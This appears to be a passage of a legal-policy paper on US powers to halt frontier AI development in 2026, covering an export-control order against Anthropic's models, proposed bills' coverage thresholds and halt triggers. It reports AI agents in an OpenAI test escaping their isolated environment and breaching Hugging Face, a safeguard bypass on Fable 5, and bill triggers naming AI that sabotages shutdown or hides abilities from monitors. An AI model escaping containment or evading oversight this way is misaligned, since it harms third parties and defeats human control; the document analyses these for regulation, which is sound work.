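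On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

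David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, did not resolve the dispute. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from every country.

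The main legal question was whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it. Weights fit export controls best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers might qualify as information needed to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory would support restricting dangerous answers, but it could justify banning all foreign access only if the company's safeguards did not work. Access is the hardest to fit because export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software over the internet.

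Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best argument for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of tool with civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. The government could add that access to a model can transfer some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can question it many times and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation.

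Harvard Law Review finds this a considerable stretch. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Its deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The wording of the rules seems to favor the critics.

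No court decided the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. Three days later the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic cooperated and never challenged the order in court. Its compliance, like that of the centrifuge companies in the 1960s, is weak evidence of the government's legal power, but it shows how quickly a legally doubtful order can work when a company chooses not to contest it.

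The order did not forbid training, the weights stayed where they were, and American citizens and permanent residents on the staff could still use both models. Export law can interfere with a domestic training run mainly by requiring the developer to get a license before its foreign researchers work with controlled weights. A company that depended on those researchers might have to pause, but others could continue. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might remove some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

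The controls on chips do not fill this gap. In a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the department restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centers, in any country, that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule applies to exports and later transfers abroad, so it does not stop an American developer from buying chips for a data center in Texas.

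WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department appears to be claiming more authority in its new rule on remote access than it did before. The department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. A court reviewing the new rule could treat that history as evidence that the department lacks the authority it now claims.

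The same November rule also made direct control of weights harder, because it removed the control-list entry for the weights of some advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Biden administration had added that entry in a January 2025 rule. The Trump administration said that May that it would withdraw the rule, but did not formally repeal it until November. To control weights now, Commerce would have to write a new entry or send another individual letter. It can do either without Congress, but an order that covered purely domestic work would no longer be an export control.

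### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the closest thing to a born-secret rule outside nuclear energy. When somebody applies for an American patent, defense agencies can inspect the application. If one of them decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes.

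The Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions in any field, including those developed without government money or information. An official could therefore use it to keep a new training method from spreading without showing any connection to nuclear weapons. The Act also requires a decision about a particular invention, which avoids much of the uncertainty of a born-secret rule.

The reach of a patent secrecy order depends mostly on whether the inventor seeks a patent. If a developer keeps its method as a trade secret, or publishes it without applying, officials may never see an application. An order also restricts only disclosure and patent rights, so the company could keep using the method in its own laboratory if it told nobody unauthorized. Treating a training run as a forbidden disclosure would be very hard to defend if the company meant to keep the resulting model to itself.

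The Act would be useful to copy for one purpose, delaying the publication of a dangerous method until officials had looked at it. But officials would see only the work that researchers sent in, and someone who wanted to publish could avoid the patent system. Congress would have to create a separate duty to report, which would raise all the constitutional problems of restricting speech.

### Voluntary review and the White House accord

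The other arrangements of 2026 depend on developers' consent. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and assigned the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

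Participation is voluntary under the order, which also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing an AI model. The government therefore cannot cite that section as authority for stopping a release, whatever the test results. The review comes when a model is nearly ready to leave the company, so it would usually miss dangers that arise during training or internal use.

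HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is when the government can impose export controls. Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and worked with officials on the risks, and it still received the June 12 letter. After that, other developers had good reason to cooperate. HSF Kramer also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations. Such pressure can delay a release, but it leaves companies guessing about the rules. Semafor reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish details of the review framework.

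The second arrangement is a White House accord on AI that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If an auditor found that a training run was dangerous and told the board, the board might stop it. If the board refused, the government could not use the accord to force the company to stop the run. The accord also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it.

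Such promises can work while all the companies want roughly the same thing. They are least dependable when one company thinks it is about to win, which is also when a halt might matter most. Mark and Scher conclude that agencies will need new legislation before they can require approval for AI development. Rozenshtein draws a similar conclusion from the June order, which rested on disputed facts and gave no clear standard. He wants Congress to set proper standards and define a process.

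By December 2026 Congress had turned to exports again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January, but Lau and colleagues write that the party's AI policy is still unclear. Stricter chip controls would make it harder for foreign developers to train frontier models but would not stop American developers.

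## Choosing what an AI statute would cover

Before Congress gives anyone the power to stop AI work, it has to define which work that power covers. A statute could define that work by the computation used in training, the finished model, the size of the developer, or the research behind the model. The main proposals of 2026 rely on computation, capability and company size. Some researchers would also classify AI research as secret, much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear research.

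### Four possible objects of control

Training compute is the closest equivalent in AI to fissionable material. Both are scarce, expensive and measurable. A compute threshold exempts small experiments, much as the 1946 Act exempted small research plants. The comparison weakens as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. Computation also leaves no material that officials can weigh afterward, so the count of operations usually comes from the developer's own records.

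The 1954 Act covered nuclear plants according to what they could do, and Congress could write a similar test for finished AI models. But while an engineer can calculate a reactor's power from the drawings, a developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it after training, when the weights already exist and somebody can copy them.

Nuclear law has no real counterpart to a test based on the developer's size. The 1954 Act required a license from anyone who wanted a reactor, and exemptions for small users depended on how much material they held. A small company with plutonium is no safer than a large one. Size tests are still useful in AI because they spare universities and start-ups a lot of paperwork, and officials can check revenue in a company's accounts. But they work badly if the dangerous development happens at a company with little revenue.

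Research knowledge corresponds to Restricted Data. A training method, like a bomb design, is easy to copy and almost impossible to withdraw once shared. But most nuclear weapons research was done by people with clearances in government laboratories, while machine learning researchers work in companies and universities all over the world, and most of their results have ordinary uses.

### The definitions in three proposals

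Three proposals from the summer of 2026 combine these tests differently. Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a planned law that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described on September 3 as forthcoming.

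| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Sanders-Casar proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations | An AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
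| Developer | Anyone who has trained such a model or started to | A company that operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | Any person or entity |
| Higher tiers | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. Both cover the previous 36 months | None | None |
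| Changes by officials | Thresholds can only rise | Yearly updates to both definitions | None described |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors intend a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A PDF of the bill dated the day before its introduction prints the figure as "10✖26", which read literally is 260. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into stages.

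The size tiers in the FRONTIER Act decide which companies must publish safety plans and pay for outside checks. The emergency power applies to every frontier developer, regardless of size, and expressly covers development, deployment and internal use. A laboratory with little revenue could spend $10 billion of investors' money without reaching either upper tier, but the government could still order it to stop.

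The wording is less clear about a model that is still in training. Under the bill, a foundation model is one that somebody has made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce, and a frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that a half-trained model, which nobody has used, is not yet a frontier model. A court might well reject this, because the bill also covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A drafter could remove the doubt by covering any run that has passed the threshold or that the developer plans to take past it.

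The bill's affiliate rule has a similar weakness. It combines the revenue and spending of related companies, but read literally, it counts only those linked through an intermediary. A laboratory owned directly by a rich parent company might therefore fall outside the upper tiers, which the sponsors presumably did not intend.

The AI Kill Switch Act values computing power at the market price of cloud computing, so a developer that owns its chips cannot claim a run was cheap. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of the covered technology and companies within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so the figures in the bill might last only three months. The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

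Sanders and Casar avoid the weakness of counting operations or dollars by defining the capability they fear. Their definition is much wider than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system needs only to match human performance. The summary does not say whether that means an average person or an expert. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on the market. It would also give companies a strong reason to stop making such claims about their models.

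### Information that is already public

The FRONTIER Act treats public information very differently than the Atomic Energy Act does. Its emergency power requires a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines to exclude risks from information that people could already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A model therefore could not be halted for an answer that only repeats a published textbook chapter on toxins.

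The definition of Restricted Data has no exclusion for information that is already public. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren declined to lift the injunction even though two weapons reports had been on open library shelves.

The words "substantially similar form" would reopen the question of whether a combination of public facts can be secret. Suppose a model reads forty harmless papers and turns them into working instructions for making a pathogen. Every fact is public, but no library has the instructions in a similar form, so the exclusion probably would not apply. That seems right, because selecting and combining facts is what a capable model adds. The government used this idea in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article, but the bill uses it to judge whether a model is dangerous.

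The exclusion also does not count other AI models as public sources, so a developer could not defend its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. This closes a loophole, but as more of the internet is written by AI, the developer may find it hard to prove that a person wrote a particular page.

### A training run for internal use

Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It will use the finished model only inside the company, to write software and help design the next model. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. The computation then costs about $208 million:

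1.5 × 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 3.75 × 10^11 chip-seconds

3.75 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 104 million chip-hours

104 million chip-hours × $2 = about $208 million

With 50,000 chips the run would take about 87 days.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the model and its developer, though it may not cover models still in training. Internal use by a company that does business across state lines would probably count as use in interstate commerce. But this one run costs far less than the $1 billion in spending that defines a large developer, so if the company is a start-up, it would not have to register with the government or publish a safety plan. It would not have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins when a developer deploys a model to outsiders. It would have to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of the weights, but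 the government would have no routine way to learn of the run before such an incident.

That is a serious gap in a halt power. An AI statute could fill it with a reporting duty like the one the 1946 Act placed on inventors. Companies of any size would have to file a short notice before any run above the threshold.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the model would pass the $100 million test, but a company that offers nothing to outsiders would not be a covered entity. If the company also sells another large AI system that earns $500 million a year, it would probably qualify because of that product, and the internal model might then be covered too. Even then, the bill lists stopping the system from running, cutting off users and shutting it down, none of which clearly includes stopping a training run. The secretary could try to cover internal use in a yearly update, but a company would probably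 argue that such a large change needed a vote in Congress.

Nobody could say in advance whether the Sanders-Casar ban covered the run, because the ban would apply only if the finished model matched human performance across a broad range of tasks. In that case, the company would have developed a banned system even if no outsider ever used it. The proposal would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had set rules. That pause might stop the run before it began, but the proposal's summary does not define "advanced".

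### Cheaper chips and better methods

The results change when the company can produce an equally capable model for less money. Suppose first that a new chip is two and a half times as fast at the same hourly price. The run still takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but its cost falls to about $83 million.

Better training methods reduce the number of operations instead. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, so the present rate may well differ. If the computation needed halved every eight months, the company would need only 7.5 × 10^25 operations eight months later.

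| Version of the run | Operations | Cost | Above 10^26 operations? | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 × 10^26 | $208 million | Yes | Yes |
| Faster chips | 1.5 × 10^26 | $83 million | Yes | No |
| Better methods | 7.5 × 10^25 | $104 million | No | Yes |
| Both | 7.5 × 10^25 | $42 million | No | No |

The model is equally capable in every row, so the Sanders-Casar definition gives the same result each time. The numerical tests give different results even though the danger is the same. In this example, better methods alone would take the model below the FRONTIER Act's threshold in under five months, or in about eight at the slow end of Epoch AI's range.

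A dollar threshold also allows more computation as chips improve, even if no one amends the statute. At the original price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. With the faster chip, it buys 1.8 × 10^26, so companies could train considerably larger models before the AI Kill Switch Act applied to them.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that when training becomes more efficient, the leading developers usually put the compute they save into a larger run. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore still cover the most advanced models, and those below it would be cheaper models that only match what the leaders had a year earlier. This answer is good if the main danger is that a company loses control of the world's most capable system, but poor if the danger is help with biological weapons. A model that can give such help is just as dangerous after better ones exist, and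 many more companies can then afford to build it.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem more worried about covering too many companies than too few. The new under secretary for AI security would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account better algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if cheap chips take many ordinary models past 10^26. But better algorithms are a reason to lower them, which only Congress could do. The AI Kill Switch Act's yearly updates suit the problem better because officials could change its definitions in either direction, although companies planning a training run would be less sure which rules they would face.

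A compute threshold is probably most useful for deciding when a developer must notify the government, because before training starts the developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use but cannot know exactly what the model will be able to do. The government could then test the finished model. A dangerous result should bring a model under the halt power even if its training run fell below the threshold. A statute could use revenue to decide which companies pay for audits, but revenue is a bad way to decide which companies the government can stop.

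### The case for classifying AI research

The table also suggests the best reason for controlling research. When someone publishes a method that halves the computation needed for a model, every developer who reads the paper gains as much as it would from doubling its supply of chips, and no compute threshold prevents this.

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and propose a separate control for each. A regulator would approve training runs and releases, while government agencies would have the power to classify research on building more capable models. Researchers could publish those findings once the government declassified them. Mark and Scher consider this a sound policy but do not say that it should be a priority.

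The argument for classification is strongest while a halt is in force. If the government stopped the largest training runs for a year so that safety research could catch up, each new method published during that year would bring smaller or foreign developers closer to what the halt was meant to delay. Classifying those methods would protect the time the halt had gained. Companies may also lose less than it seems, because they already keep many of their best methods as trade secrets. Mark and Scher add that secrecy would keep valuable American research from rival countries.

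Mark and Scher's historical evidence is weaker. They note that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and that there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group having one, and suggest that nuclear secrecy may have contributed indirectly. But the scarcity of fissionable material probably explains the absence of terrorist bombs better, and Mark and Scher write that atomic weapons "required infrastructure". Where methods are public and chips are widely available, prevention would depend much more on secrecy.

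They also leave it unclear whether research would be secret from the start, as under the born-secret doctrine, or only after an official had classified it.

### Andreessen's account

Officials may have discussed classifying AI research before Mark and Scher wrote about it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described meetings with the Biden administration in a December 2024 interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024. By his account, when officials heard the objection that the mathematics of AI was already public, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to AI mathematics if it decided it had to.

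Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave his own version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He recalled telling a White House official that AI is mathematics, so restricting models would mean outlawing some mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

The two accounts agree on the main point, but they are not independent. Both men run the same investment firm, which funds technology start-ups, and Andreessen said the meetings played a key role in his decision to support Trump. Horowitz did not name the official, and his version describes a claim about what the government could do, not a plan to do it. The Biden administration's main AI controls required companies to report safety tests and restricted exports of some model weights, and neither made research classified.

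David Sacks, then the Trump White House's adviser on AI, replied "True" on X in March 2026 after a video of Andreessen's remarks resurfaced, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. Sacks had not worked for the Biden administration, so his reply shows that he believed the story but does little to confirm it.

If the official did say this, he or she was probably wrong about existing law. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor ordinary classification covers AI methods that a company develops with its own money, so classifying them would take a new act of Congress.

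Horowitz's objection about mathematics is a weak argument against limits on computation. A limit on large training runs would leave everyone free to study the underlying mathematics, just as a limit on uranium enrichment does not outlaw physics. The objection is much stronger against classification, which would forbid people to share some mathematical results. Horowitz also wondered whether nuclear secrecy had slowed fundamental physics, but said he did not know what the government had kept classified.

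### Open publication and work abroad

Much of AI research is already public. Mark and Scher themselves write that training methods resemble, and sometimes are, the techniques taught in graduate courses. A law cannot make people forget these techniques. Supporters of classification can reply that the next discovery still matters, as the carbon measurement did in 1940, when fission was already public knowledge. But an AI developer that misses one good method can often find another.

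American secrecy also would not bind researchers in other countries. Horowitz pointed out that, despite classification, the Soviet Union got the bomb, including exact copies of its most closely guarded parts, and concluded that secrecy had done nothing useful. He goes too far, because secrecy may fail to stop spies and still delay a country that has to steal a design. The centrifuge supports his argument better, because European scientists developed it themselves while the AEC was holding American firms back.

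The foreign objection has a good reply that does not come from nuclear history. A foreign developer that cannot buy enough American chips has the most to gain from methods that need fewer of them, so keeping those methods secret would make chip controls more effective. But the shortage also gives that developer a strong reason to look for such methods itself. Secrecy would probably cause some delay, perhaps months for one method and longer for another, but nobody can say how much.

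A born-secret rule would make the foreign problem worse in one respect. If a laboratory in Beijing published a method covered by the American law, an American researcher could still break that law by explaining the method to a colleague. Any AI classification law would therefore need an exclusion for public information, as the FRONTIER Act has for catastrophic risk. With that exclusion, the law could no longer keep a method secret once it had been published abroad.

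### Which algorithms are dangerous?

Suppose a graduate student finds a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). It halves the computation needed to train a small model that forecasts rain. She does not know whether it would work on a language model a thousand times larger.

Suppose a student develops a new optimizer for training AI models. If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act and restricted "all data" on the training of AI models, her result would be secret at once, along with most of what she learned in class. If Congress restricted only methods that greatly reduce the cost of frontier AI, she would need to run an experiment that might cost millions of dollars to find out whether the law applied. The optimizer might also be harmless on its own but very valuable when combined with somebody else's method.

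Officials could keep a list of restricted methods and update it as the field changed, much as nuclear officials have long used detailed guides to decide what is secret. People could obey the list only if it were public, but publishing it would show every competitor which methods to look into.

A narrower rule would specify whom it covers and leave the choice of algorithms for later. It could require developers that need permission for large training runs to show the government certain research before publishing it, and give an official a few days to object. This would work much like the AEC's access permits. The rule would not cover a graduate student, so it would miss her discovery if it proved important. That is a real drawback, but the companies with the most chips are also best able to discover what works at large scale.

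### The loss of outside safety research

Secrecy would also keep dangerous methods from people trying to make AI safer. Developers do not fully understand how their own models work, and Mark and Scher call the inner workings of AI models "famously inscrutable to humans". Outside researchers can find mistakes that a company has missed or would rather not mention. If the details of training were secret, these researchers would have to trust much more of what a company said.

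Supporters could answer that the government can give security clearances to outside researchers, as the AEC did for employees of private firms. The FRONTIER Act already provides for licensed outside assessors who would see unredacted company material. Cleared critics can be very useful, as Ray Kidder showed when he contradicted the government's expert in the *Progressive* case, but he already worked at a weapons laboratory. A student with a new idea, or a foreign scientist, might wait months for a clearance or never get one, and officials would be choosing who could check their own decisions.

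Congress could also exempt safety research from classification. This would help with work such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, although the results might show people how to misuse the model. In other cases the exemption would be hard to apply. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company could describe the same paper as safety research or as product development. Officials would then have to judge each paper, often knowing less about the subject than the people who wrote it.

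## Writing the order to stop: trigger, procedure and penalty

After deciding which AI work to cover, Congress has to decide what officials must show before they stop that work, how a company can challenge them, and what the penalty is for refusing. Of the four main bills, the FRONTIER Act covers these points most fully. It would let the government stop training, release or internal use before any harm occurred. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after something had gone wrong, and the government probably could not use it to stop an ordinary training run.

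The other two bills contain no halt order. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would stop work by making it a crime. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to Energy Department testing and forbid them to release a system if they refused.

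| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for stopping work | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The system counts as superintelligence, or a general pause is in force | The developer has not taken part in federal testing |
| Must something have gone wrong? | Yes | No | No | No |
| What stops | Running the model and access to it; training is doubtful | Development, deployment or internal use | Development and deployment | Deployment |
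| For how long | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Permanently for superintelligence; until new rules exist for other advanced AI | Until the developer complies |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison | At least $1 million a day |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the mildest of the four. A developer would comply by taking part in the tests and handing over what the department asked for, which could include the model's code and weights. The developer could still release a model that did badly on the tests, unless Congress passed another law.

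Sanders and Casar would have Congress make the decision in advance, so no official would need to find that an emergency exists. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems short of superintelligence would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended. The 1946 Act similarly made industrial uses of atomic energy illegal until the AEC had studied them. The drawback is that a company would receive no order to stop. It would have to judge for itself whether its next model might violate the ban, and its executives could go to prison if they judged wrongly.

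### An incident or a risk

The Kill Switch Act, as its sponsor put it to the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
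- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only one of these requires death or damage, so the trigger is better than it first sounds. If a model in public use hid an ability from the company's monitoring software, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown before anyone was harmed.

But the incident must already have occurred, and outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) Suppose a laboratory test shows that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the developer plans to release the model the next morning. The secretary would have to wait, because the test result is not a covered incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes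 a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which is much wider than the power in the bill's text.

Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would probably not have authorized that order, because the government complained that somebody had found a way around the model's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had reported $100 million in damage.

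The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary issue an order after finding that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving non-public help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

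This would cover the virus example. The weakness is the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, the definition requires the risk to be imminent, not the harm. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk today. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so whether a risk qualifies depends almost entirely on how a court interprets "material". Judge Warren also set no minimum probability when he compared the two possible mistakes in the *Progressive* case.

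An incident is easier to prove than a risk because it leaves records and witnesses. An official who dislikes a company would also find it harder to invent an incident than to describe a danger. These are good reasons to prefer an incident trigger for the most severe orders, such as an indefinite shutdown. These reasons are weaker for a short pause, because a mistaken order does less harm to the company and waiting for an incident may do great harm to the public.

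As a compromise, an AI statute could list provable warning signs that fall short of an accident, such as a failed test for a dangerous ability. The NRC acted on a sign of this kind when it closed the Peach Bottom reactor because operators were asleep. The statute could also define imminent harm as harm that might happen before officials could complete an ordinary hearing, since that delay is the reason for having an emergency power.

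### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is a good test case for both bills. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents broke out, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also reached four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

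Lieu's office cites this breach as a reason for the Kill Switch Act, but the bill might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI described the test as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The bill exempts structured testing, and the company could argue that everything its agents did was part of such testing.

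The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment when they attacked another company's computers. OpenAI had intended them to practice hacking, but not to hack Hugging Face, so the attack looks like the pursuit of an unintended goal. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could decide the question either way. That uncertainty makes it a poor basis for an emergency order.

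The sponsor's print is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably were not thinking of this kind of case. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers need to be able to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without risking a shutdown each time they succeed. The drafters could fix the problem by limiting the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

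The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no general exemption for testing, but the commerce secretary would still have needed to find a material risk of much greater harm than the breach itself seems to have caused. An unplanned attack on a real company by agents that had escaped from a test would be fairly good evidence of such a risk. But OpenAI was already moving to contain the agents by July 20, so the most useful order would have been a narrow one barring similar tests until the company repaired its safeguards.

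### What an order could stop

The FRONTIER Act would allow that narrow order. The secretary could suspend all work on a model, or only its use by certain people, for certain purposes or without certain safeguards. For example, an order could stop a company from using a model to write its own software while still letting the company's safety researchers study the model. The bill's definitions leave some doubt about whether they cover a model still in training.

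The order would also apply to modified versions of the model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could make small changes to a halted model, rename it and carry on. The order would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them. An unrelated company that had independently reproduced the model's abilities would need a separate order, just as the government needed a new injunction for each newspaper in 1979.

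The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The action "may include" stopping inference (running a model to produce answers), cutting off users, or shutting the system down, but the list does not mention training.

A government lawyer would stress the words "may include", which normally mean that the list is not complete. The lawyer could also point to another part of the bill, on the technical abilities a company might have to maintain, which mentions changing the "compute allocation" for a system. Taking away a model's chips would stop its training. A company's lawyer would answer that every action on the list concerns a system in use, and that the bill calls the whole scheme a "deployment-corrections framework". Courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it. They would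 also be reluctant to find a power to stop AI research in a clause that does not mention it. The company would probably win if the case concerned an ordinary training run.

The result might differ for part of a modern training run. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. The model has to run to produce the answers, so an order to stop inference would stop this stage too. It would not clearly stop the earlier and usually longer stage, in which the model learns by predicting text that people have written. The government's power should not depend on which training method a company is using at the time, and adding the word "training" to the list would fix this.

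The two bills that would shut down dangerous systems also differ on what should happen to the weights. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them, along with the system's operating records. The Sanders-Casar proposal would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Preserving the weights helps investigators find out what went wrong, and it protects the company if a court later cancels the order. But it also leaves a dangerous file that somebody could steal or run again. A drafter could require the weights to be kept under government seal at first, and allow them to be destroyed only after a court had reviewed the order.

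### From the incident to a judge

The table applies each procedure to the dates of the Hugging Face breach to show how fast it would move. It assumes that each bill was already law and covered the breach, that OpenAI reported on the last permitted day, that an order came the same day, and that both sides then used all the time they had.

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI learns that its agents were responsible | July 20 | July 20 |
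| Report to the government | August 4 (15 days) | July 23 (72 hours) |
| Order takes effect | August 4 | July 23, as a provisional order |
| Company asks the department to reconsider | August 6 (48 hours) | August 2 (10 days, for a hearing) |
| Department answers | August 11 (5 days) | September 1 (30 days) |
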